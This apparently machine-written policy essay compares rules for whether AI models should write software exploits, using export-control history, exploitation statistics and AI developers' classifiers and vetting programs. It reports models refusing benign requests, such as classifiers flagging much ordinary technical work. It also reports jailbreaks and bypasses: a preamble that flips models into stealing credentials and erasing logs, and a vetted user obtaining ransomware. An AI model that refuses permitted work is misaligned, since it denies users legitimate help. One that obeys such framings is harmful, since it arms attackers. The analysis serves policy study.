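Security researchers thought the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of intrusion software was broken from the start. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, pointed out that BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing how the operating system ran, as did many tools for patching and monitoring software. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy*, argued that a program's "standard" behaviour is whatever its programmers intended, and that in general nobody can derive that intention from the code. The definition therefore still depended on intent, although it was meant to avoid judging anyone's intent.

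In 2015, the United States proposed its own version of the controls, which would have required a licence for commercial penetration-testing products and potentially for any exploit sent abroad. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after many objections. Moussouris, a technical expert in the later negotiations, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that licensing under the 2013 text could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks.

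In December 2017 the members narrowed the controls to cover "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than its "operation" or communication with it. They also exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), guidance from the US export-control office, explains how the controls apply. An exploit, published or not, needs no licence under these rules, although separate rules cover military exploits. A product specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software may need a licence. The disclosure exemption depends on who receives the material and whether the purpose is to fix the flaw. Another exemption does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's permission.

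Wassenaar is a mixed precedent for the feature-based line. Governments singled out command and control, one of the features an AI would refuse to write under this line, and kept it on the list after four years of criticism. But they made the rule workable by adding conditions about people and purposes. BIS also decided that payloads that are themselves intrusion software should be treated as such even if they have command-and-control functions, which leaves them uncontrolled.

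### The argument in four premises

Applied to an AI model, the case for the feature-based line rests on four claims.

1. Defenders need the early stages, from the crash script to at least some demonstrations of code execution.
2. Harmful payloads, evasion, persistence, command and control, and self-propagation give attackers far more than they give defenders.
3. Refusing those features costs defenders little.
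4. A model or a classifier can recognize the features when it meets them.

All four are largely empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be wrong. Deriving the rule from them requires the value judgement that a developer should turn away some honest users if that denies criminals much more. The rule also depends on the assumption that a partial obstacle is worth having, which Culp shared when he wrote of raising the bar for novices.

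The best evidence that defenders need demonstrations comes from the disclosure debate. Makers dismissed flaws until someone produced code, and buyers and engineers used the code to check repairs. Most of this evidence is testimony from researchers, who benefit from publishing, as Schneier acknowledged. It also doesn't settle how much a demonstration must show, since one maker may accept a crash while another insists on proof that an attacker can run code.

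Anthropic makes a current version of the claim about attackers when it defines its prohibited category by an asymmetry. It offers no data for the claim. It concedes that evasion has defensive uses, and those uses extend to removing data. Anthropic also only partly supports the feature-based line, since Claude Fable 5 blocks exploit development as well. It cites the security community's long-held view that disclosure does more good than harm, but uses that view to justify letting the model find vulnerabilities.

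Supporters could also argue that weapon features are easier to reuse than a PoC. The PoC for the file-transfer flaw becomes less useful to attackers as customers install the patch, and it shows those customers exactly what to repair. Code that hides from EDR or maintains remote control doesn't depend on that flaw, so a single answer from a model could assist many attacks.

The claim that refusing weapon features does little harm to defenders needs separate evidence, because a feature can heavily favour attackers and still be something defenders badly need. Supporters can argue that far more people have to verify a flaw than have to imitate a determined intruder for weeks, and that the specialists who do the latter can buy commercial tools. BIS notes that much penetration-testing software is specially designed to deliver and control intrusion software. This shows that such tools exist, but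 it is also evidence of steady legitimate demand for the features that AI models would refuse to write.

The Wassenaar experience most directly challenges the claim that a model can recognize weapon features. A supporter can answer that the 2013 definition failed because it described a basic technique, changing how a program runs, and that a model could look for something more specific, such as encrypting a stranger's files. Bratus and colleagues proposed a more specific definition themselves, which would control software that secretly sends data out of a computer, since surveillance depends on doing so. But their definition exempted transmissions made with the informed permission of the user or administrator, and a model often can't tell from the code whether anyone has given that permission.

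If the four claims hold, the rule has a practical advantage over vetting because it requires no proof of identity. The lone researcher who cannot join an organization's access tier could still get a demonstration of the file-transfer flaw, and a criminal with a convincing cover story would not get the worm.

### What changes when a model does the work

The disclosure norm applied to people who, like Jang, already understood the flaws and had a working exploit before deciding what to leave out. Readers had to fix the errors in his Exchange script themselves, which kept out those who lacked the skill. Someone without that skill could now ask a model to fix the script. The repaired version would still contain no evasion, persistence or command and control, so the feature-based line would permit the repair, even though the errors had made the published file safer.

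The benefits also change, because a model's answer reaches one person, while a published PoC reaches every customer and every maker of detection products and embarrasses the company responsible for the flaw. If the person who gets the answer reports the flaw, many of the same benefits can follow, but an attacker will keep the code private. However, Culp's complaint that publication arms every novice at once does not apply to a single answer.

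Defenders of public PoCs often say that attackers already have the code. This was a fair point about ProxyLogon, which several groups were exploiting before Jang posted a PoC. The argument is weaker when a user brings a model a newly discovered flaw, because the model may be writing the first exploit for it.

Coordinated disclosure also gave software makers time to prepare, and GitHub considered whether attacks were under way. A rule based only on features would treat a request for the file-transfer PoC the same the day before the patch as a year after it. Accountability is also easier for GitHub, which can contact a project's owner and watch what happens to a public file. A model usually has only a stranger's description of what the code is for.

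The Wassenaar controls may be a closer comparison than the publishing norm, because they distinguish an exploit from the means of producing one. Bratus and colleagues objected that controlling the means would restrict automatic exploit generation, which they considered the most promising way to analyse flaws and decide which to fix first. A general-purpose AI model is probably not "specially designed" to produce exploits, so the controls may well not apply to it. But it can produce them, and under the US rules a product built to do so can need an export licence even though the exploits do not.

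## The case for refusing every working exploit

Under the feature-based line, a model would write the script that opens the calculator on the file-transfer server but refuse to write the implant that hides there. The opposing view is that a model shouldn't give a stranger even the calculator script. A developer with this view would have the model stop helping unvetted users around stage 2, when a crash becomes an effect someone can control, or at the latest before stage 3, when the server runs commands chosen by the exploit's author.

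### The exploit as the scarce part

Writing a working exploit for a new flaw requires knowledge of that particular flaw, and nobody can download one until somebody has written it. Much of the remaining work in an attack is ordinary programming or can be done with reusable tools. Metasploit supplies payloads that work with many different exploits, and a script that runs a harmless command can often run a harmful one instead. By this argument, a model that writes the exploit but withholds the payload does the hard part for the attacker and withholds only what the attacker could download.

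Criminals do seem to have little trouble obtaining the later parts. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes groups that specialize in breaking into networks and hand their access to others, who carry out the ransomware attack. The median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the break-in. Many of these groups get in by tricking people rather than by exploiting software, but an intruder who used an exploit could join the same arrangement.

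Anthropic's tests also suggest that exploiting flaws is harder than finding them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model nearly matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic grades results on one of those tests in five steps, from a crash to full control over what the program does next. It treats anything above the second step, the ability to write to memory, as a more serious risk. A cutoff around stage 2 would fall at about the same place.

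Other figures suggest that exploits are less scarce than the argument requires. The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint counts 21,667 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first half of 2026 in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, and finds public or functional exploit code for 19% of them, or roughly 4,100. It tracked only 239 flaws under active attack over the same months. If exploit code were all that attackers lacked, they would probably be attacking far more of the flaws that already have it.

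Supporters can reply that working exploits may still be scarce because much published exploit code does not work. According to Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026), VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for about 10,480 flaws in 2025, and much of the increase over the previous year was fake or broken code generated by AI.

Many attackers don't need an exploit. Exploits were the most common way into the networks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, but they accounted for only 32% of intrusions. The argument also depends on the reliability work of stage 4 being ordinary engineering, which it may not be for well-defended targets.

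### How soon attacks follow disclosure

The second part of the argument concerns timing. When the maker of the file-transfer server releases a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and customers are exposed to anyone who can exploit it before they install the patch. In 2008 the computer scientist David Brumley and three colleagues showed that software could automate this comparison and produce inputs that triggered the flaws behind several Microsoft patches. The problem remains, and Anthropic gives it as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation.

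Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days in 2025, as Kutscher reports. Mandiant counts from the day the maker publishes a patch to the first observed attack (xm4ch1ne, 2026, *The find-fix asymmetry*), so a negative figure means that attacks began before the patch existed. The mean was 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22, five days for 2023 and minus one day for 2024.

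VulnCheck measures something different and gets a much longer interval. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 495 vulnerabilities that the company added to its list of known exploited flaws between January and June. For each one, Garrity compared the earliest evidence of exploitation with the day its entry appeared in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The median gap was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with about 29% in 2025.

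The two results are compatible. A few zero-days that attackers used for months before anyone noticed can pull a mean below zero but barely move a median. VulnCheck's interval also grows when attackers exploit a years-old flaw for the first time. The starting points differ as well. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) uses the CVE date as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw, though Garrity says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the reality is more complex.

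Mandiant's negative figure is more alarming but supports the argument about patches less, since nobody can derive an exploit from a patch that does not exist yet. The three quarters of VulnCheck's flaws that attackers exploited only after publication are more relevant. Some of those attackers could have learned from the patch or the public report, though the dates don't show how many did. Organizations take roughly 48 to 76 days to repair critical web flaws, according to xm4ch1ne, so an exploit that a model produced in the first week would work against many targets for more than a month.

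So far there is little sign that AI has sped up this early exploitation. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 newly published flaws within 31 days in the first half of 2026, close to his figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, even though the number of published CVEs had risen by 45% in six months. The difficulty of writing exploits may still limit attackers, in which case a model that wrote them for anyone would remove an important barrier. Or attackers may already have as many usable flaws as they want, in which case an early cutoff would prevent much less harm. The gap in Flashpoint's figures between flaws with exploit code and flaws under attack supports the second explanation, unless most of that code is broken.

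### Why developers block some harmless requests

A developer that refuses working exploits must also decide how to handle requests that might lead to one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a two-stage filter. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Both stages make mistakes, so the developer has to choose whether to err toward blocking harmless requests or allowing harmful ones.

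Suppose that 10,000 people ask for help with security code and 100 of them are attackers who want a working exploit. A classifier on a lenient setting might stop 90 of the attackers and 100 honest users, while a stricter setting might stop 99 attackers and 1,000 honest users. The stricter setting turns away 100 more honest users for each additional attacker it stops. These numbers are invented, but real classifiers face this kind of tradeoff. A developer could reasonably accept it if one exploit can compromise thousands of servers and a blocked user loses only an afternoon.

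Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are likely to be benign, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. These extra blocks form a safety margin, which Anthropic also values as a buffer against jailbreaks. Someone who tricks the classifier slightly may get an answer the developer would have preferred to block but that does little harm.

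Anthropic had to defend this approach within days of releasing Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

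During the suspension, Anthropic also tested other models on the same flaw. All of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and two models from OpenAI. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but if the finding is right, the jailbreak reached only the margin, as the margin is meant to ensure. In that case, the new classifier also made ordinary programming harder to withhold a demonstration that people could already get elsewhere.

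### How much legitimate work the classifiers interrupt

Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company recognized its safeguards would block some benign requests at first. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) presented that figure alongside reports from customers whose harmless questions the model had refused.

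Hard technical work fared much worse than the average session. Anthropic tested several models on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design.

| Model | Calls flagged | Trials affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | 37.5% |

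When a classifier flagged a call, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored only 18.7% on its own, so these substitutions probably lowered Fable 5's result.

The 42% figure overstates the effect of the cyber safeguards, perhaps by a lot. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable 5's classifiers also screen for biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models, and that FrontierBench includes tasks in at least one of those fields. Anthropic gives one total for all the classifiers. According to the same article, when a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, while a program that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal unless its author has set up a fallback.

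The models in the other two rows matter more for the argument because they also refuse to write exploits for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code but that its classifiers block exploit generation and penetration testing. Anthropic expects the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 5% of OpenAI's PoC tasks with default safeguards, yet it triggered no classifier on FrontierBench. A developer can therefore refuse nearly all exploits without disrupting general technical work. Most of the disruption on Fable 5 came from the size of its margin and from its other classifiers.

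thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, calls the smaller margin a great trade for anyone who can accept 99% protection instead of 100%, and asks why Anthropic could not apply it to Fable. Anthropic's answer, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, is that a more capable model needs a wider margin. Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but still more than Opus 5. It also lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did only for flaws that other models could find.

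### What defenders lose

A benchmark of general engineering can't measure the loss to people who work with exploits, because the model is meant to refuse them. An engineer at the firm that makes the file-transfer server could ask Opus 5 to find where the length check is missing and add it, then rerun the crash script to see whether the server survives. If the fix blocks one route to the vulnerable memory but misses another, the script will no longer crash the server, but an attacker may still get in. Trying to exploit the fixed version is a much better test, but the model would decline to help with it.

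The large amount of broken exploit code causes a similar problem. A defender who finds a supposed exploit for her company's software has to find out whether it works before she wakes colleagues to install an emergency patch. Under an early cutoff, the model could explain the code in general terms but could not repair it and show that the threat is real.

Safeguards also block work further removed from any exploit. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, recounts asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of a common version-control program. The tool refused, citing restrictions on "violative cyber content". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it expects the safeguards on its strongest model to create more friction than it ultimately intends, and that they may stop work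 that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

### Whether vetted access makes up for it

The usual reply is that defenders can regain access by verifying their identity. Helton's experience partly supports this. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program approved him within a few days for dual-use work, though not for ransomware. He then found that Claude Opus 4.7 would write ransomware for him anyway, and he judged that the vetting process "wasn't exactly robust". This is a single account from April 2026, before Anthropic introduced its current tiers. Still, an early cutoff with weak vetting would inconvenience honest users the company doesn't know and do little to stop criminals who apply for access.

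Stricter vetting would exclude more honest people. The offensive tiers are mostly for organizations, so someone who tests clients' networks alone or writes free security tools usually can't get the full capability. Access can also depend on location. When the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 in late June, some US organizations got access first, and partners abroad had to wait.

Vetted access can also begin after a model's release. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before extending them to Daybreak Blue. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and promised cyber access through its verification program "in the near future".

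People who rarely need an exploit are the least likely to have applied in advance. They include the administrator of a small hospital's network, the volunteer who maintains a free program, and the student who comes across one serious flaw. Garrity notes that CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. If approval takes a few days, as it did for Helton, an administrator who applies the day she hears of such a flaw may not get access until after the deadline to patch it.

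## The case for judging the user or the added help, not the code

The feature-based line and the early cutoff put the limit at different stages, but both define it by the code. Supporters of two other rules think the code alone isn't enough to decide whether a model should provide it. Supporters of an authorization rule ask whether the user has permission to attack the target system. Supporters of an uplift rule ask how much the model's answer adds to the tools and information people already have.

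### Permission instead of features

Suppose a hospital hires a tester to attack its file-transfer server, and she runs the stage 3 script that opens the calculator. A thief who runs the same script against the same server commits a crime in most countries. An authorization rule therefore depends on who is acting, on whose systems and with whose consent. OpenAI limits its vetted users to systems that they "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze". Anthropic bases its high-risk dual-use category on the same distinction.

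OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that the same request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", could come from someone preparing a patch or someone preparing a break-in. Restrictions meant to stop the break-in have therefore hindered good-faith work. Two months later, OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model. It wants identity checks and other objective criteria to supply that evidence, because it doubts that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

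OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit for a flaw in React Server Components, a technology for building websites. The flaw had been public for five months. GPT-5.5 refuses an ordinary user and offers a version scanner or detection rules instead. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on. The user then asks for a test on a live target, using a command that only reports basic facts about the machine, and GPT-5.5 declines even if the user is vetted. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, builds the live attack and tests it on the practice server. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more capable, so the answers differ almost entirely because of how much OpenAI trusts the user.

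Neither request mentions who owns the live target. OpenAI has checked the user in advance and relies on the user for the rest. Anthropic similarly asks a red team to confirm that someone with authority will approve each test, since tests that haven't happened yet can't be verified on an application form. Both companies monitor users to catch those who break such promises. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, and OpenAI warns that it may limit access through outside platforms, where it can see less of the user and the purpose. Helton compares the arrangement to rules that require banks to attach a real identity to every account, under which "willful blindness" to a customer's crimes is no defence.

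Anthropic and OpenAI have applied the idea differently. According to Lawfare, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited number of trusted organizations, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and relaxed its safeguards for security workers who verified themselves. Under OpenAI's approach, a criminal can try to jailbreak the model as well as try to get through the vetting, but many more defenders get the model. OpenAI also kept part of the feature-based line, and in May it still blocked stealth, persistence and malware deployment for users with ordinary trusted access.

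### What an identity check can miss

Some applicants for trusted access will lie. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI acknowledges that a bad actor might gain access, its identity-verification supplier might fail, and banned users might return under new names. OpenAI's application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". In April the company was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, so even a low error rate could admit several criminals. Anthropic requires more for its offensive tier. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A patient criminal group could probably assemble all of that, though the effort would deter many others.

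Criminals can also use access that somebody else obtained honestly. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group of outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it to selected organizations. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. By that account, the group had not used the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Anthropic now expects offensive teams to use phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks. These measures should be more reliable at stopping people who steal passwords than at stopping insiders.

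Tighter checks also exclude honest people. A one-person testing firm can't meet the two-tester requirement, so it needs an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability instead. Location can also count against an applicant. An October version of Anthropic's program page lists the legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the capabilities or that access "could be compelled", presumably by a government. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. The developer is then judging political risk as well as authorization, so a skilled tester abroad may fail for reasons unrelated to her conduct, even though a foreign hospital's consent is as valid as an American one's.

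Stated intent is poor evidence, although believing what users say about themselves would let a developer avoid these problems. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to search cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, download them and erase the logs. The requested actions were identical each time, but all three models refused with one preamble and complied with another, which anyone who learned of it could copy.

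*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite mistake, with models refusing people who had permission. Its 2,390 prompts came from a competition in which student teams defend live networks against professional attackers, so every claim of permission was true. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests the gap wasn't only due to students mentioning permission when they asked for riskier things. Some of the drop may be chance, since a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Newer models may also behave differently.

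Both results are evidence against letting the model decide from the conversation whether a user has permission. They are much weaker evidence against checking permission elsewhere and passing the result to the model, which is roughly what vetting does. Campbell and colleagues themselves favour this approach, since authorization in real security work is explicit and can be audited.

### Judging what the answer adds

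An uplift rule avoids most questions about who the user is. If the user can already download a working exploit, a model that writes another one gives him little, whoever he is. But if nobody has an exploit yet, the model could give him something he couldn't get elsewhere.

Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a policy essay from a security lab that tests AI models, recommends weighing four things.

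- Harmfulness: some requests are much more likely to serve a crime. Code that encrypts large parts of a file system in a non-standard way usually points to ransomware.
- Technical complexity: material from an undergraduate course is easy to find, so refusing it prevents little. Expert knowledge is harder to find, and most of the people who need it work for organizations that can pass a check.
- User context: a new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques is more worrying than a long-standing user with a record of defensive research.
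- Temporal context: exploiting a newly published flaw is more dangerous than exploiting one that most owners patched years ago.

Irregular uses the last of these to derive a possible policy of refusing to write exploitation scripts for n-days that have just become public, but writing them for older ones that most systems should have patched. Besides simply answering or refusing, a developer could answer and monitor the user, or answer after verification.

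Technical complexity is the only factor that directly measures uplift, the help the model adds. Harmfulness resembles the line based on the code's features, and user context is a weak form of vetting. A flaw's age matters for two reasons, and one can hold without the other. An older flaw usually has more public exploit code, so the model adds less, and fewer unpatched targets, so an attack does less damage. But some old flaws have no public exploit and still affect many neglected servers, and VulnCheck's records include flaws that attackers first exploited years after publication.

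Linder and colleagues, who also worked at Irregular, later developed the approach into five measures. Two concern harm (how much of an attack the model would carry out and how much damage the attack could do), and two concern defence (how much the answer would improve security and how often legitimate users ask for it). The fifth, technical complexity, affects both, because a more difficult exploit gives both attackers and inexperienced defenders more that they couldn't have found by searching. High uplift therefore justifies a refusal only if attackers would gain more from it than defenders.

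Complexity is also an imperfect guide to whether people can already get an exploit. Writing one that defeats modern memory protections takes great expertise, but an AI that supplies it adds almost nothing if a reliable copy has been public for years. An AI developer that relied on complexity alone would still have its model refuse the request.

Anthropic's limit on "high-uplift" vulnerability finding depends more directly on how the model compares with existing tools. If many other widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is beneficial to let Fable find it too, so that someone can fix it.

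Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks follows the same logic. One of its four measures, "capability gain", is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing scanners, exploit toolkits and public models. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would therefore have been rated serious in December 2021 but is rated zero today, which Anthropic says is "because the baseline moved".

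The illustration concerns finding a flaw, and exploits are more complicated. A public exploit may be fake, broken or written for another version. An expert can repair it in an afternoon, while a novice may get nowhere without a model, so the same answer gives the expert little uplift and the novice a lot. Anthropic's capability measure gives most weight to help that experts would value. This suits a developer worried about rare, severe attacks, but it could understate the danger of giving thousands of novices a repaired script for an old flaw.

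### One request under three rules

The rules can be compared by applying them to one request, for the stage 3 script that opens the calculator on one known build of the file-transfer server. In the new case, the maker released a patch yesterday and nobody has published a working exploit. In the old case, the patch is five years old and working exploits are public. In either case, the person asking may be the hospital's tester, whom the developer has vetted, or a stranger.

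| Rule | New flaw, vetted tester | New flaw, stranger | Old flaw, vetted tester | Old flaw, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Write | Write | Write | Write |
| Authorization-based | Write | Refuse | Write | Refuse |
| Uplift-based | Refuse | Refuse | Write | Write |

All three rules let the vetted tester have the script for the old flaw. In each of the other cases, one rule gives a different result from the other two.

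Only the feature-based rule lets the stranger have a script for the new flaw, because the payload is harmless. The stranger may then hold the first working exploit while few customers have installed the patch. Only the uplift rule denies the vetted tester a script for the same flaw, at the time when the hospital most needs to know whether attackers can get in. Only the authorization rule denies the stranger a script for the old flaw. That prevents little harm if the code is easy to find online, and it also excludes students and lone researchers.

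The published policies are closest to the authorization row. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for ordinary users but wrote it for vetted users, even though the flaw had been public for five months. Anthropic uses uplift to decide which flaws Fable may look for, but its block on automatic exploit generation has no stated exception for old flaws.

Irregular's range of responses would let a developer combine the rules, so that the model writes the script for anyone if the flaw is old but requires verification if it is new. The model would then refuse only strangers asking about new flaws, the one case in which the authorization rule and the uplift rule both require refusal. This seems better than any of the three rules alone, but the model would need to know how old the flaw is. A user who pastes in part of a program doesn't have to name the flaw, and a zero-day has no public entry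 for the model to look up. A stranger could also claim that a new flaw is an old one.

### What happens as open-weight models improve

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use, raise the baseline against which uplift is measured. If one of them could turn yesterday's patch into a working stage 3 script, a hosted model that did the same would add much less. A developer that judged only uplift would then have to let its model write the script, even though the flaw would be just as new and the hospital's server just as exposed.

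Supporters of the rule can accept this. Refusing something that attackers can produce on their own hinders them little, but it deprives defenders who rely on hosted models of real help. OpenAI said in February that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and that its own models should therefore strengthen defenders from the outset. Having criminals use a hosted model even has an advantage, because the company can see their requests and close their accounts.

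Critics can reply that the least cautious developer would set the limit for everyone. This danger is greater if the baseline includes competitors' hosted models, as Anthropic's phrase "other widely available models" appears to allow. Two companies could each relax their safeguards by pointing to the other's model, though either could still withdraw the capability. Counting only open-weight models would prevent this, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But that baseline would still overstate what novices can do, because running a large model takes hardware and skill that opening an account with a hosted service does not.

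If open-weight models become good enough at writing exploits, a pure uplift rule will permit all four requests in the table, as the feature-based rule does. A developer that still wanted to refuse the stranger would have to cite either his lack of permission or the number of unpatched servers, a reason consistent with Irregular's concern about timing.

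## What it takes to make an exploit reliable

The feature-based rule would let a stranger get the stage 3 script, which is less risky if he can't easily make it work on other people's servers. For memory-corruption flaws like the one in the file-transfer server, experts can take anywhere from a day to more than two years to turn the stage 1 crash into a reliable stage 4 exploit.

### The work between a crash and a dependable exploit

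The crash script proves only that an over-long file name damages the server's memory. To gain control, the exploit developer has to find out which data the name overwrites and whether the server uses that data to decide what to do next. If it does, the developer can try to choose the new value. Many crashes can't be turned into useful exploits. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) asked exploit developers what share of crashes could become useful exploits. The answers ranged from 1% or less to 50%.

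The author then has to deal with the operating system's defences. One randomizes memory addresses, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address will usually crash the server. The author has to learn the running server's memory layout or find a method that works without it, and this often takes a second vulnerability. Other defences stop the program if a guarded part of its memory has changed, or block code from running in memory meant for data. A researcher can switch such defences off on her own test machine, but an exploit for other people's servers has to work despite them.

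Memory also varies with the server version, the operating system, the installed language and whether the machine is physical or virtual. Some of the developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed list the versions and settings in a spreadsheet and test each combination about 1,000 times. Laboratory results can still be misleading because a real server handles other people's requests at the same time, which changes what is in its memory.

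The exploit also has to leave the server running. Taking control damages the server's memory, so the server may crash a moment later unless the exploit repairs the damage. A crash doesn't matter in a demonstration if the calculator has already opened, but it would disconnect an intruder and might alert the owner. Most of this work is unnecessary when the flaw simply lets a stranger pass commands to the server.

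### One success in twenty

Suppose an exploit succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and each failure crashes the server, which restarts before the next attempt. The expected number of crashes before the first success is (1 − p)/p. Suppose also that administrators investigate one crash in ten closely enough to recognize an attack. The table shows the results for three levels of reliability, along with the expected number of break-ins from one attempt on each of 10,000 vulnerable servers.

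| Reliability | Expected crashes before success | Chance of detection before success | Break-ins from 10,000 single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 66% | 500 |
| 50% | 1 | 9% | 5,000 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5% | 9,500 |

A success rate of 5% may be enough for a demonstration. A researcher can restart her test server after each crash, record the attempt that works and send the recording to the software's maker. The same exploit is nearly useless to an intruder who wants to get into one hospital unnoticed. On average, he would crash its server 19 times before getting in, and there is a 36% chance that his first 20 attempts would all fail. His odds are worse if the server stays down after a crash, and an exploit written for the wrong version will fail every time.

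Defenders can learn a lot from a crash. Users report the outage, and the network logs may show who connected just before it. The operating system may also save a copy of the server's memory, called a crash dump, which can contain part of the attacker's code. If the exploit uses a zero-day, the dump could help the software's maker find and patch the flaw, and the exploit would then stop working against everyone who installs the patch.

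An attacker who doesn't care which servers he gets into can accept these failures. With the 5% exploit he would crash 9,500 of the 10,000 servers and gain control of 500. The crashes would attract attention, but he might have what he wanted before most of the owners reacted.

### How long it takes experts

The most detailed figures on human effort come from Ablon and Bogart, who obtained the records of a private group of exploit developers. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records covered 207 exploits for zero-days from 2002 to 2016. For 159 of them, the researchers could measure how long the group took to produce a fully working, reliable exploit after judging a flaw worth exploiting.

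The median development time was 22 days. The developers finished 31% of the exploits within a week and 71% within 31 days, but 10% took more than 90 days. The fastest took one day and the slowest took 955. Two exploits took two years or more because of reliability problems, and one of those kept working in the laboratory but failing outside it.

These times probably understate the difficulty for most people. The developers were specialists who could reuse parts of their earlier exploits, and the records leave out some later work to make exploits reliable on more versions. The median also excludes failures. About 14% of the entries in the records never got past a proof of concept, roughly half of them because the exploit needed a capability or condition that was missing. At 22 days per exploit, a developer could finish 16 a year, but another team told Ablon and Bogart that its researchers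 each produced about four. Much of the difference is probably time spent on finding flaws and on failed attempts.

The figures count calendar days, so in one respect they overstate the effort. A developer might set a difficult flaw aside for months until a customer asked for an exploit or a new version of the software made the flaw easier to exploit.

Stronger defences had not slowed this group down. Before 2007 its developers mostly exploited the stack, one area of memory. As software makers protected the stack, the developers moved to the heap, which was more complex but had fewer protections at the time, and their development times did not change. However, many people in the field told the researchers that reliable exploits were getting harder to write, and the data end too early to show the effect of more recent defences.

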